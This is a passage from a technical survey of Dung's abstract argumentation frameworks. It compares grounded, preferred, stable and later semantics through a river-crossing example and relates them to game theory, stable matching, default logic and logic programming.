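The first holds because, if a preferred extension left some arguments undecided, at least one of them, x, would have no one-way attacker among the undecided arguments. Otherwise, the one-way attacks would form a cycle. So x would attack all its undecided attackers in return, and the extension could have included x.

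The table shows what happens as the attacks among the three routes become one-way.

| One-way attacks among c, d and g | Preferred extensions | Stable extensions |
|---|---|---|
| none | {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, g} | the same |
| g → c | {a, d}, {a, g} | the same |
| g → c and d → g | {a, d} | the same |
| g → c, d → g and c → d | {a} | none |

The condition that Baroni and colleagues describe covers only the first row. Requiring two mutual attacks covers the first two rows, and requiring one covers the first three. However, one mutual attack is not enough if the dispute also contains an even ring of one-way attacks, such as the ring formed by the two witnesses who discredited each other's critics (x → q → y → p → x). Two mutual attacks in every odd cycle are still enough in that case, so neither of these two requirements makes the other redundant.

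Zhang and Liu also show that it is enough to check the part of the graph that the grounded extension leaves undecided. A one-way ring of three can be ignored if an argument in the grounded extension attacks one of its members. They use the same idea to show that a finite framework has a stable extension exactly when some admissible set attacks at least one member of each odd cycle that contains at most one mutual attack. In the example where c attacks the self-defeating remark s, that set is {a, c}. These shortcuts are useful because testing directly whether the two semantics agree takes a lot of computation in large frameworks.

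### Belief and action

In the Nixon diamond, let q be the argument that Nixon was a pacifist and r the argument that he was not. The complete extensions are ∅, {q} and {r}. The grounded extension is ∅. The preferred extensions are {q} and {r}, which are also the stable extensions.

If this is all a person knows about Nixon, grounded semantics gives the right result, which is to suspend judgement. Choosing {q} would mean believing that Nixon was a pacifist despite equally good reason to believe he wasn't.

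The conflict between the bridge and the ferry has the same structure once argument a has defeated b, but here suspending judgement is a poor answer. When two routes are equally good, a traveller can reasonably take either, and waiting for one to become better won't get them across. Preferred semantics gives the right result, with one extension for each workable plan.

These semantics all satisfy the language independence principle, so their results depend only on the graph, which does not show whether the question is what to believe or what to do. The person who applies the theory has to know which it is. Prakken's *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* therefore proposes a semantics that uses grounded semantics for arguments about beliefs and preferred semantics for arguments about choices of action.

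Many real decisions involve both. Suppose one passer-by says that the ferry is running (v) and another says that it isn't (w). The arguments v and w attack each other, and w also attacks d. Preferred semantics alone gives {a, c, v}, {a, c, w} and {a, d, v}. A traveller who wants to take the ferry could choose the last of these and believe the first passer-by only because the report suits the plan. If the traveller treats beliefs skeptically, v and w both stay undecided. The ferry argument d then has an attacker, w, that is not out, so the traveller can't accept d. The traveller can accept the bridge argument c, because a defeats b and c itself attacks d. The traveller therefore takes the bridge, the only route that doesn't depend on choosing which passer-by to believe.

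The distinction between belief and action is a good but inexact guide. A person who has equally strong reasons to turn the heating up and to turn it down should usually leave it alone. This is a question about action, yet the reasons cancel out, as in Nixon's case. Credulous reasoning suits choices in which each option is good by itself and doing nothing is worse than any of them. If waiting until tomorrow is a serious option, it should have its own argument in the graph.

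Grounded semantics is a sensible default when acting on a bad argument could do serious harm, for example when deciding whether to convict a defendant or approve a drug. An argument in the grounded extension also belongs to every complete, preferred and stable extension, so a reasoner who accepts it would not have to give it up when switching to one of the other three semantics.

The same caution makes arguments easy to block. An opponent who can't refute an argument can produce a rival that attacks it and is attacked in return. The argument then drops out of the grounded extension unless something else defeats the rival. This is harmless when the argument is a reason to spend money, but dangerous when it is a warning. If one guard reports smoke in a building and another insists that it is only steam, the grounded extension contains neither report, but that doesn't make it safe to stay inside.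 Being cautious about accepting arguments is also being cautious about consequences only when wrongly accepting an argument does more harm than wrongly leaving it out. With warnings the reverse is often true, and credulous acceptance is then the safer test.

A third option, between these two, is to accept the arguments that belong to every preferred extension. This can accept more arguments than grounded semantics does, because different extensions may defend the same argument in different ways. Whether it should accept these extra arguments is disputed.

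### Degrees of acceptance

Credulous and skeptical acceptance sort arguments into only a few groups. Wu and Caminada (2010), in *A Labelling-Based Justification Status of Arguments*, grade arguments more finely by the set of labels each can receive in complete labellings. This set shows whether a reasonable person may accept the argument, may reject it, and may take no position on it.

Two more arguments in the river example help show the scale. One, k, is that the traveller will not get across tonight because no one has a way over. It depends on there being no route, so c and d both attack it. The other, m, is that the traveller should book a room on the far bank. It depends on the traveller getting across, so k attacks it. The example also includes s, the self-defeating remark about the weather, which is attacked only by itself.

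| Argument | Possible labels | Status |
|---|---|---|
| a | in | strong accept |
| m | in, undecided | weak accept |
| c, d | in, out, undecided | undetermined borderline |
| s | undecided | determined borderline |
| k | out, undecided | weak reject |
| b | out | strong reject |

Whichever route the traveller chooses, k is out and m is in. If the traveller chooses neither, k and m are both undecided. So a reasonable person may decline to accept m but cannot reject it.

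The set of labels an argument receives across all complete labellings could be any of the eight subsets of in, out and undecided, but two of these never occur. The empty set is impossible because every framework has a grounded labelling, which is complete. The set containing only in and out is impossible because any argument the grounded labelling makes in or out has the same label in every complete labelling. An argument that is in under one complete labelling and out under another must therefore be undecided under the grounded labelling.

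A reasoner can find an argument's status without listing all the complete labellings. The status is strong accept if the grounded extension contains the argument and strong reject if the grounded extension attacks it. Otherwise, the status depends on whether some admissible set contains the argument and whether some admissible set attacks it.

| Some admissible set contains it | Some admissible set attacks it | Status |
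|---|---|---|
| yes | no | weak accept |
| yes | yes | undetermined borderline |
| no | no | determined borderline |
| no | yes | weak reject |

For m, the admissible set {d, m} answers the first question. No admissible set attacks m. Such a set would have to contain k and defend it against d, but only c attacks d, and c also attacks k.

The scale distinguishes arguments that the usual tests group together. Grounded semantics accepts none of c, d, k, m and s, so it treats them alike. Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics groups m with c and d, although no reasonable person can reject m, while many would reject c or d. Skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics picks out m but does not separate c from k.

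An argument is strongly accepted exactly when it belongs to the grounded extension. Every argument that belongs to all preferred extensions is strongly or weakly accepted, but a weakly accepted argument may be missing from some preferred extensions. Suppose again that c attacks s, and that s attacks a further argument t. If the traveller takes the bridge, s is out and t is in. If the traveller takes the ferry, s and t are both undecided. Since t is never out, it is weakly accepted, but it doesn't belong to the preferred extension in which the traveller takes the ferry.

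The same idea applies to conclusions. Caminada, in *An Overview of Labelling-Based Justification Status*, gives a conclusion the best label that any argument for it has, ranking in above undecided and undecided above out. Both c and d support the conclusion that the traveller will reach the far bank. This conclusion is in if the traveller chooses either route and undecided if the traveller makes no choice, so it is weakly accepted even though each argument for it is only borderline. Caminada leaves it to the application whether weak acceptance is enough to act on. It might be enough to reserve a room with free cancellation, but not to pay for one in advance.

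## Why Dung's semantics became the common starting point

By 2020, Google Scholar listed more than 4,000 citations of Dung's 1995 paper, according to Baroni, Toni and Verheij. The theory probably spread so far because it covers more than debates. Dung argued that it also applies to problems in economics and to several logics that other researchers had developed for their own purposes. He conceded that nobody can formally prove a theory of argument correct and that convincing examples are the only evidence available. In each example, he chose what to treat as arguments and attacks, then showed that solutions already used in that field were extensions of the resulting graph.

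| Field | Arguments | x attacks y if | Established solution | Counterpart in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative games | ways to divide a payoff | some players would all gain from x and can secure it themselves | von Neumann–Morgenstern solution | stable extension |
| | | | core | set of unattacked arguments |
| Stable marriage | possible couples | they share a person who prefers the partner in x | stable matching | stable extension |
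| Default logic | conclusions with their assumptions | x's conclusion contradicts an assumption of y | Reiter's extension | stable extension |
| Pollock's theory | defeasible arguments | x rebuts or undercuts y | indefeasible arguments | grounded extension |
| Logic programs | derivations | x derives P and y relies on "not P" | stable model | stable extension |
| | | | well-founded model | grounded extension |

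### Dividing a payoff

In a cooperative game, players can form coalitions, and each coalition can secure a certain amount for its members to share. The problem is how to divide the total among all the players. A division counts as an argument if it shares out everything and gives each player at least what that player could get alone. Division x attacks division y if some coalition could break away from y, meaning that every member gets more under x than under y and the coalition can secure enough to cover their shares in x.

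John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in 1944, defined a solution as a set of divisions of a payoff that do not attack one another and that together attack every division outside the set. A stable extension has the same definition, with arguments in place of divisions.

Dung takes an example with three players in which any two players, or all three, can secure 2 units, and one player alone gets nothing. One solution is the set {(1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1)}:

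1. No member attacks another. In a move from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), for instance, only player 3 gains, and player 3 alone can secure nothing.
2. The members attack every other division. If two players got at least 1 unit each, they would use up the whole 2 units, and the division would already be in the set. In any other division, at least two players therefore get less than 1. Those two can form a coalition and take 1 unit each, which is a division in the set.

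Even the equal split (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) fails, because players 1 and 2 both gain by leaving player 3 out.

The game has infinitely many other solutions, and some of them are unfair. One consists of every division that gives player 3 exactly ½ and splits the remaining 1½ between players 1 and 2. If a division outside this set gives player 3 more than ½, players 1 and 2 can both gain by cutting player 3 back to ½. If it gives player 3 less than ½, player 3 can team up with whichever of the other two gets less, and both gain. Dung compares such solutions to an apartheid society.

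"Accepted together" has an unusual meaning here. The traveller at the river cannot accept both the bridge and the ferry, because only one of them can happen. The divisions (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) all belong to the same extension, even though only one of them can happen. They are the outcomes that a society with this standard of behaviour would tolerate, and the standard doesn't determine which one occurs.

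The *core* of a game is the set of divisions that no other division attacks. In this game it is empty. Each pair of players in an unattacked division would have to get at least 2 units, since otherwise the pair would leave. Adding up the three pairs counts every player twice, so the three players together would need at least 3 units, but there are only 2 to share. When every argument is attacked, the grounded extension is also empty, so a skeptical adviser could not recommend any division.

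Young, Kohan Marzagão and Murphy (2019), in *Applying Abstract Argumentation Theory to Cooperative Game Theory*, study a game in which any two players can secure 10 units and all three can secure 20. The core contains every division that gives nobody more than 10. If player 1 gets more than 10, the other two share less than 10, so they can leave, split 10 between them and both gain. That division gives player 1 the remaining 10, so it belongs to the core. The core therefore attacks everything outside it, and all four of Dung's semantics select it.

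Dung proved that the four semantics agree when a framework has no endless chain of attacks. Young and colleagues show that they can also agree when such chains exist, as in this game. In the sequence (4, 4, 12), (4½, 4½, 11), (4¾, 4¾, 10½) and so on, each division attacks the one before it, since players 1 and 2 can always get slightly more by leaving.

Young and colleagues also complete the list of matches between Dung's extensions and concepts from game theory. Complete extensions are the *subsolutions* that the economist Alvin Roth defined in 1976, and the grounded extension is Roth's *supercore*. Roth had proposed them because some games have no von Neumann–Morgenstern solution. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had expected every game to have one, and wrote that a counterexample would require a fundamental change in their theory. About twenty years later, William Lucas constructed a game with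 ten players and no solution. The economist Martin Shubik then pointed out that such games describe meaningful economic systems. Dung suggested using preferred extensions in place of these solutions, since every game has at least one preferred extension.

A stable extension is what graph theory calls a *kernel*, but of the framework's graph with all its arrows reversed. A kernel of a directed graph is a set of points with no arrows between them, such that every point outside the set has an arrow into it. Moses Richardson proved in 1953 that every finite directed graph without odd cycles has a kernel, so every finite framework without odd cycles has a stable extension. This also follows from the earlier result that preferred and stable semantics agree on these frameworks.

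### Matching couples

In the stable marriage problem, each man ranks all the women and each woman ranks all the men. A matching is stable if no man and woman both prefer each other to their partners. In Dung's framework, each possible couple is an argument, and one couple attacks another if they share a person who prefers their partner in the attacking couple.

Suppose Carl prefers Ann, Dan prefers Beth, Ann prefers Dan and Beth prefers Carl.

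| Couple | Attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carl and Ann | Carl and Beth | Carl prefers Ann |
| Carl and Beth | Dan and Beth | Beth prefers Carl |
| Dan and Beth | Dan and Ann | Dan prefers Beth |
| Dan and Ann | Carl and Ann | Ann prefers Dan |

The four attacks form a ring, as they did for the two witnesses who discredited each other's critics. One of the two stable extensions pairs Carl with Ann and Dan with Beth, which gives both men their first choice. The other pairs Carl with Beth and Dan with Ann, which gives both women theirs. The grounded extension is empty. If Ann comes to prefer Carl, nothing attacks the couple Carl and Ann. Accepting that couple rules out Carl with Beth and Dan with Ann, which leaves Dan with Beth. All four semantics then give this matching.

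The stable extensions are always exactly the stable matchings. If two couples share a person, one couple attacks the other, because that person prefers one partner to the other. So nobody has two partners in a conflict-free set. If the set also attacks every couple outside it, at least one person in each of those couples prefers their partner in the set, so the two would not leave their partners for each other.

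The graph does not rank the stable matchings. Bistarelli and Santini (2019), in *An introduction to optimal stable marriage problems and argumentation frameworks*, add weights to the attacks so that a modeller can look for the matching that is best for the men, the women or both groups on balance.

### The love triangle

A stable matching always exists when each couple takes one person from each of two groups. Dung drops this condition and lets any two people marry. In his example, a man and a woman love each other, and of three other people, p₁ loves p₂, p₂ loves p₃ and p₃ loves p₁. Loving someone here means preferring that person to everybody else.

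There are ten possible couples. Nothing attacks the man and the woman who love each other, and this couple attacks the six couples that would join one of them to somebody in the triangle. That leaves three couples:

- p₁p₂ attacks p₃p₁, because p₁ prefers p₂.
- p₂p₃ attacks p₁p₂, because p₂ prefers p₃.
- p₃p₁ attacks p₂p₃, because p₃ prefers p₁.

Whichever of the three couples marries, one partner would rather be with the person left out, who would rather be with that partner than alone. A conflict-free set can contain at most one of the three couples and leaves another unattacked, so the framework has no stable extension. Its only preferred extension, which is also its grounded extension, contains just the couple formed by the man and the woman who love each other.

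Dung used the triangle to show that a missing stable extension does not prove that a knowledge base contains a mistake, though it can be a good reason to check for one.

### Defaults, levels and derivations

Dung proves that every theory in Raymond Reiter's default logic can be translated into arguments whose stable extensions correspond to the sets of beliefs that Reiter's logic allows. Default logic uses rules of the form "if p holds, and nothing contradicts j, conclude w". An argument consists of a conclusion and the set of assumptions j behind it, and it attacks any argument with an assumption that its conclusion contradicts. For example, Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. One default leads from "Quaker" to "pacifist" if nothing contradicts "pacifist", and another leads from "Republican" to "not a pacifist" if nothing contradicts that. The two arguments attack each other, so there are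 two stable extensions, each containing one argument, and they match the two sets of beliefs that Reiter's logic allows.

Dung also uses the match to criticise Reiter's logic. Suppose a theory contains the fact q and the default "if nothing contradicts 'not p', conclude p". Applying the default contradicts the assumption it depends on. Reiter's logic then allows no set of beliefs, so it does not support q. In the graph, the argument for p attacks itself and the argument for q has no attackers, so preferred semantics accepts q. The grounded extension also gives default logic a skeptical version, which Reiter's definition does not provide.

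John Pollock determined which arguments survive by sorting them into levels. Every argument is at level 0, and an argument is at the next level if no argument at the current level attacks it. An argument is *indefeasible* if it appears at every level from some point onwards. The river crossing gives this sequence:

| Level | Arguments |
|---|---|
| 0 | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | a |
| 2 | a, c, d |
| 3 | a |
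| 4 | a, c, d |

At level 1, c drops out because b and d attack it, and d drops out because c attacks it. Both return at level 2 because their attackers are missing from level 1, and both drop out again at level 3 because they attack each other. Only a is indefeasible, and {a} is the grounded extension.

The agreement arises because two steps in Pollock's procedure equal one application of the function F, which gives the arguments that a set defends. Levels 1, 3, 5 and so on are therefore F(∅), F(F(∅)) and the rest of the sequence that builds the grounded extension. If every argument has finitely many attackers, the indefeasible arguments are exactly the grounded extension. Otherwise, Pollock's procedure may accept fewer arguments.

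An earlier section described how derivations in a logic program attack one another and how stable extensions match stable models. Dung also proves that the grounded extension matches the *well-founded model*, an interpretation that can leave some statements undefined.

The result depends on what counts as an argument. Take a program whose only rule is "p if p". Nothing in it derives p, because a derivation would have to start from p itself. The argument for "not p" therefore has no attackers, and p is false. Dung also considers a version in which each single rule is an argument, whether or not its conditions can be derived. In that version, "p, because p" and "not p" attack each other, so there are two stable extensions, one with p true and one with p false. These correspond to *Clark's completion*, an older interpretation that reads the rule as "p if and only if p", which holds whether p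 is true or false. The two rival interpretations of logic programs therefore use the same criterion for accepting arguments and differ only in what they count as an argument.

The strongest part of Dung's case is that conflict-freeness and defence, without any adjustment for each field, lead to the solutions that economists and logicians had reached separately. Merely translating a formalism into a graph would show little, because almost any set of conflicts can be drawn as a directed graph.

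### Where the match with logic programming breaks down

Later researchers asked whether the match extends to other ways of interpreting logic programs. Many of these start from *three-valued stable models*, which label each statement true, false or undefined. Yining Wu, Martin Caminada and Dov Gabbay showed in 2009 that these models correspond to complete labellings. In *On the Equivalence between Logic Programming Semantics and Argumentation Semantics* (2014), Caminada, Sá and colleagues then compared the special cases of these models and labellings.

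| Complete labelling | Three-valued stable model | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| grounded: fewest arguments in | well-founded: fewest statements true | yes |
| preferred: most arguments in | regular: most statements true | yes |
| stable: no argument undecided | stable: no statement undefined | yes |
| semi-stable: fewest arguments undecided | L-stable: fewest statements undefined | no |

As before, "fewest" and "most" refer to set containment. The last row fails because several arguments can support the same statement. A program about the river crossing shows the problem:

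- bridge, if not ferry
- ferry, if not bridge
- s, if not s
- map
- map, if not ferry and not s

The first two rules give the choice of route, and the third is a self-defeating remark. Under the fourth, the traveller needs a map, and the fifth gives a second, redundant reason for the map. The arguments for the ferry and for s both attack N, the argument from the fifth rule.

If the traveller takes the ferry, N is out and only the argument for s is undecided. If the traveller takes the bridge, N is undecided too, because s is. Semi-stable semantics therefore allows only the ferry. L-stable semantics allows both routes, because the traveller needs a map either way and s is the only undecided statement in both cases. The L-stable answer is better here, because N is a superfluous reason to carry a map and should not rule out the bridge.

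Choosing another semantics for the graph would not help. If the fifth rule concluded "toll" instead of "map", the arguments would attack one another exactly as before, so the graph would be the same. But N would then be the only argument for the toll, so the bridge would leave two statements undefined and the ferry one, and L-stable semantics would allow only the ferry. To match L-stable semantics in both cases, a semantics would have to give two different answers for the same graph. Caminada and colleagues prove that, under this translation, no semantics for Dung's graphs can reproduce L-stable models.

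The problem does not arise when translating graphs into logic programs. *Syntactic and Semantic Connections between Logic Programming and Argumentation Systems*, by Sá, Dvořák and Caminada, describes a translation that turns each argument into one rule, which accepts the argument if none of its attackers is accepted. The river graph becomes "a", "b if not a", "c if not b and not d" and "d if not c". Every statement now has exactly one argument, so all the pairs in the table match, including the last one. *On Strong Equivalence Notions in Logic Programming and Abstract Argumentation* (2026) confirms that translating a graph into such a program and back returns the original graph.

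Full logic programs need a richer kind of graph. Alcântara, Cordeiro and Sá (2024), in *On the Equivalence between Logic Programming and SETAF*, use the frameworks of Nielsen and Parsons, in which several arguments can attack jointly. They give each statement a single argument, and a set of arguments attacks it if the set blocks every way to derive the statement. Nothing can then attack "map" in the river program, because the fourth rule has no conditions, so semi-stable semantics allows both routes. Alcântara and colleagues prove that all the pairs in the table match under this translation. Alcântara and Cordeiro (2025), in *On the Equivalence Between Logic Programs and Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, show the same for graphs that add a relation of support.

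### Agents with no common logic

Because Dung's theory is general, argumentation frameworks could let different systems exchange knowledge without first adopting a common language. Dung points out that many teams will contribute to any large knowledge base, and that they will use different languages because no single formalism has every desirable property. He cites David Poole's proof that no system for default reasoning can satisfy five basic requirements at once.

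Suppose agent 1 at the river is a route planner that compares distances, agent 2 is a program with rules about prices and public notices, and agent 3 is a local resident. They could not easily agree on a common logic. But if they agree that a attacks b, b attacks c, and c and d attack each other, they can all work out that a is in and b is out, without knowing how the others reached their conclusions. The traveller can also check the result without understanding the route planner.

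The method also carries over from one subject to another. The debates about diet and about two drugs that Baroni, Toni and Verheij describe have the same graph as a debate about vaccination, so the extensions found for one apply to all three.

Agreeing on the arrows can still be hard. If agent 2 believes that a stranger's word cannot count against an official notice, it will reject the arrow from a to b, and the graph offers no way to settle the dispute. The agents also have to recognise when two of them are making the same argument in different words. Dung's theory reduces what agents must agree on, but they often need knowledge of the subject to agree on the rest.

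### Is attack enough?

Baroni and colleagues suggest reading Dung's theory as an "attack (or conflict) calculus", which began with arguments but no longer depends on them. The love triangle example supports this reading, since a possible marriage is hardly an argument in the ordinary sense. They also warn that treating the theory as a self-sufficient account of argumentation oversimplifies, since it covers only the second of their three steps.

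Critics mainly object that Dung's framework represents only attacks, while real arguments also support each other and vary in strength. Preferences and weights, covered earlier, address strength. Researchers have added most of the other missing features, usually in a way that keeps Dung's framework as a special case.

Dung's graph has no arrow for support. If a ranger confirms that the notice at the river has lapsed, the confirmation is an isolated point with no effect on a. *Bipolar* frameworks add a second kind of arrow to represent support, but support has several meanings. On the *deductive* reading, anyone who accepts the ranger's report must accept a, so a refutation of a also counts against the report. On the *necessary* reading, nobody can accept a without the report, so a refutation of the report also counts against a.

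On a third reading, *evidential* support, every accepted argument must trace back to evidence that needs no support itself. *Evidential-Based Higher-Order Set Argumentation Framework* (Tang, 2026) considers two arguments that support only each other. A strict semantics rejects both because neither rests on evidence. Tang's alternative allows them to be both true, both false or both undecided, since evidence may turn up later. Tang compares this to the theory of relativity, which some physicists defended before experiments confirmed it. Each semantics is reasonable for some purposes, which is a reason to leave support out of the basic theory and let the modeller choose a version. The modeller can also build support into the arguments themselves, as ASPIC+ does with subarguments.

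In a *higher-order* framework, an attack can itself be attacked. Suppose b reports only that a notice is posted at the bridge. Agent 3's news is compatible with that report but means that the notice is no reason to avoid the bridge, so a should attack b's attack on c. The traveller can then accept a and b together and still choose either route. In a Dung graph, the modeller would have to split b into two arguments, one that the notice is there and one that it closes the bridge.

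Tang (2025), in *Encoding higher-order argumentation frameworks with supports to propositional logic systems*, goes further by letting attacks and supports be the source of an arrow as well as its target. The 2026 framework also allows sets of arguments, attacks and supports to act jointly. Tang notes that an earlier framework with evidential support and higher-order attacks gives the same results as Dung's when it contains no supports, every element is treated as already supported, and attacks target only arguments.

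**Degrees of acceptance.** The 2025 paper also replaces the three labels with numbers from 0 to 1. When a graph has no supports and no attacks on attacks, one version subtracts each attacker's value from 1 and multiplies the results to get an argument's value. In the river example, this gives a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 − d and d = 1 − c. Any two values for c and d that add up to 1 satisfy these equations, such as 0.7 and 0.3. If every value strictly between 0 and 1 counts as undecided, the solutions reduce to the three complete labellings. The numbers allow finer distinctions, but they don't break the tie between the bridge and the ferry, because the graph contains no information that favours either one.

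*Abstract dialectical frameworks*, which Gerhard Brewka and Stefan Woltran introduced in 2010, give each argument its own condition for acceptance. The condition for c is that neither b nor d is accepted, and the condition for a seat on the two-seat tandem is that the other two people are not both riding. A condition can also express support, for example by making c acceptable only if the traveller has a map. Dung's framework is the special case in which every condition requires all the attackers to be rejected. *On the Equivalence Between Abstract Dialectical Frameworks and Logic Programs* (2019) shows that one class of these frameworks matches logic programs even for L-stable models.

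Because these extensions reduce to Dung's theory when the extra features are absent, researchers can test a new proposal against results they already trust. Not every system follows this pattern. Defeasible Logic Programming, for example, evaluates arguments by its own method.

Each extra feature also adds to what the agents have to agree on. The route planner and the resident may both rate an argument at 0.7 and mean different things by it, and two agents may interpret a support arrow differently. Agents that already share a scale or a meaning lose useful information by recording only attacks, but for agents that share neither, attacks may be the only part of the dispute they can reliably pool.

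## Disputed verdicts: odd cycles, floating acceptance and what people judge

Dung's verdicts on simple disputes are hard to fault. When a attacks b, b attacks c, and nothing attacks a, all four of his semantics accept a and c. Researchers still disagree about two slightly larger patterns. One is a ring of three arguments, each of which attacks the next, and the other is *floating acceptance*, in which two rival arguments each defend the same third argument. Some have proposed semantics that treat these patterns differently, and several teams have tested which verdicts people agree with.

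### Rings of three

Suppose the traveller can take the bridge (c), the ferry (d) or the ford (g), and compares them two at a time. The bridge beats the ferry, the ferry beats the ford, and the ford beats the bridge, so the attacks among the routes are c → d → g → c. As before, a defeats the closure notice b.

None of Dung's semantics accepts a route. To defend c, a set must attack g, but only d attacks g, and c attacks d. The same problem arises for d and g because, as Baroni and colleagues point out, every argument in the ring attacks the one that would defend it. Labelling c as in also leads to a contradiction, because d is then out, so g is in, so c must be out. The only complete extension is therefore {a}, and there is no stable extension, as in Dung's love triangle.

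In a ring of four arguments, the labels can alternate between in and out all the way round. There are two ways to do this, so there are two preferred extensions. The same is true of every even ring, but in an odd ring, alternating the labels always leaves two neighbours with the same label.

Critics find it strange that the verdict depends on whether a cycle has an even number of arguments. Suppose witnesses stand in a ring and each says that the next one is a liar. With four witnesses, a listener may believe the first and third, or the second and fourth. With three, the listener cannot believe any of them, although one honest witness and two liars would be a consistent story.

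A defender of Dung can reply that consistency is not enough. A listener who believes the first witness has to dismiss the third, who calls the first a liar. But only the second witness speaks against the third, and the listener has already rejected the second. If the listener has another reason to trust the first witness, that reason belongs in the graph as a further argument, where it can break the cycle.

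The reply is weaker when other arguments depend on the ring. The earlier argument k was that the traveller will not get across tonight because no one has a way over, and m was that the traveller should book a room on the far bank. All three routes attack k, and k attacks m. Since every route is undecided, so are k and m. If the three routes had tied and attacked one another, m would have belonged to every preferred extension. Yet the circular ranking only makes it harder to choose a route, not to cross the river.

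### Floating acceptance

With only the bridge and the ferry, m is a floating argument. It belongs to both preferred extensions, {a, c, m} and {a, d, m}, but grounded semantics leaves it undecided along with c, d and k.

The argument for accepting m is by cases. The traveller takes either the bridge or the ferry, and k fails either way, so the room will be useful. Grounded semantics does not allow this reasoning because it gives each argument a single label, so the doubt about the route carries over to k and then to m.

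The case against is that no one can defend the position {a, m}. Someone who accepts m and is challenged with k has to name a route, but neither route is among the accepted arguments.

The philosopher John Horty criticised floating acceptance in 2002 with an example about conflicting evidence. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) quotes his report that most people who heard the example were "suspicious of the floating conclusion". In a similar case at the river, an old map shows no ferry. One stranger says that a ferry leaves from the north landing and that the south landing is abandoned. Another says the reverse. The two stories contradict each other and both count against the map, so preferred semantics accepts that there is a ferry. But since the strangers disagree about where it leaves from,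 they may both be wrong.

The two examples have the same graph, but reasoning by cases is sound only for the room. The traveller makes one of the two cases true by choosing a route, whereas both strangers may be wrong. A modeller can represent that possibility by adding an argument that witnesses who disagree so badly are both unreliable. This argument attacks both stories, so the old map is accepted. Prakken defended reinstatement in the same way, by adding the missing attack.

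### Repairs that keep defence

*Semi-stable* semantics gives a verdict even for finite frameworks that have no stable extension. Bart Verheij proposed the idea in 1996 and Martin Caminada developed it in 2006. A semi-stable extension is a complete extension S whose range (S plus the arguments it attacks) is not strictly contained in the range of any other complete extension. Every finite framework has at least one. If a framework has stable extensions, they are exactly its semi-stable extensions.

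Adding an isolated remark that attacks only itself therefore leaves the extensions for the original river crossing unchanged, at {a, c} and {a, d}. If c attacks the remark, however, {a, c} has the larger range, so semi-stable semantics drops the ferry, as stable semantics does. Semi-stable semantics also leaves the ring of three undecided, because it still requires an extension to defend its members.

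*Ideal* semantics, which Dung and others introduced in 2007, is less cautious than grounded semantics. The ideal extension is the largest admissible set that lies inside every preferred extension. Suppose someone at the river says "Don't believe agent 3, or me", which attacks both a and itself, and agent 3 has an answer, so a attacks the remark in return. Now every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {a, c} and {a, d}. Their intersection, {a}, is admissible, so it is the ideal extension.

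Ideal semantics does not accept floating arguments. In the example with the room, the preferred extensions share a and m, but {a, m} does not defend itself against k, so the ideal extension is {a}. This suits a reasoner who wants a single position that can be defended against every objection.

### Repairs that give up defence

Verheij's *stage* semantics compares the ranges of all conflict-free sets, not just those of complete extensions. In a ring of three, it gives each argument an extension of its own. On the larger river graph, with a and b, the ring of routes, k and m, it gives four extensions. Three are sensible: {a, c, m}, {a, d, m} and {a, g, m}, each of which leaves one route outside its range. The fourth, {b, d, m}, is not. It lets the traveller believe the closure notice and ignore the news that the notice has lapsed, even though nothing attacks that news. The set still qualifies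 because no conflict-free set has the whole graph in its range, and this one misses only a.

*CF2* semantics, which Pietro Baroni, Massimiliano Giacomin and Giovanni Guida introduced in 2005, avoids this by following the direction of the attacks. It divides the graph into *strongly connected components*. Two arguments belong to the same component if a path of attacks leads from each to the other, and an argument on no such loop forms a component by itself. A set S is a CF2 extension if one of these conditions holds:

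- The graph has a single component and S is a naive extension, meaning a largest conflict-free set.
- The graph has several components, and for each component C, the part of S inside C is a CF2 extension of what remains of C after deleting the arguments that S attacks from outside C.

For the river with the ring of three routes, the steps are:

1. Nothing attacks a, so accept a.
2. Delete b, because a attacks it.
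3. The routes c, d and g form one component. Any two of them conflict, so choose one.
4. Delete k, because the chosen route attacks it.
5. Nothing that remains attacks m, so accept m.

The extensions are {a, c, m}, {a, d, m} and {a, g, m}, so the traveller can book the room. Without a, b would be accepted and c removed. The remaining attack, d → g, would no longer form a ring, so CF2 would divide the remainder again, accept d and remove g.

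CF2 does not require accepted arguments to be defended. A traveller who accepts c has no answer to the ford, which attacks it. CF2 also gives strange results for some even rings. In a ring of six, 1 → 2 → … → 6 → 1, the set {1, 4} is a maximal conflict-free set and so a CF2 extension. It leaves out 3 and 6, although it attacks their only attackers, 2 and 5. The *stage2* semantics of Wolfgang Dvořák and Sarah Gaggl uses stage extensions inside each component and gives only {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}.

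Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, propose a further variant, *SCF2*, designed to satisfy two new principles. First, an extension that contains none of an argument's attackers must contain the argument itself, unless an odd cycle is involved. The set {1, 4} violates this principle because it contains neither 2 nor 3. Second, deleting an argument that every extension attacks should change nothing, since no reasonable person would bring up such an argument.

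Preferred semantics violates the second principle. Suppose agent 3 is absent, and the argument for the ferry, d, now includes the ferryman's remark that the closure notice is from last year, so d attacks b. The only preferred extension is then {d}, which attacks b. If b is removed, both {c} and {d} are preferred. The notice therefore blocks the bridge even though nobody can defend the notice. A modeller could also avoid the problem by making the ferryman's remark a separate argument.

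Cramer and van der Torre find that, of nine common semantics, only grounded, complete and naive semantics satisfy the principle about deletion, and only stable semantics satisfies the one about odd cycles. SCF2 satisfies both. Like CF2, it does not require accepted arguments to be defended.

### Attackers that nobody can accept

The earlier remark e, that nothing said at the river can be trusted, attacks itself but still blocks every other argument under Dung's semantics. For such cases, Ringo Baumann, Gerhard Brewka and Markus Ulbricht proposed *weak admissibility*, under which a set need not defend itself against an attacker that has no chance of being accepted.

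The definition is recursive. The *reduct* of a conflict-free set E is what remains after removing E and everything E attacks. E is weakly admissible if none of its attackers belongs to a weakly admissible set of the reduct. For {a, c}, the reduct contains only e. Since no conflict-free set contains e, {a, c} is weakly admissible, and so is {a, d}. The set {b, d} is not weakly admissible, because its reduct contains a and e, {a} is weakly admissible there, and a attacks b.

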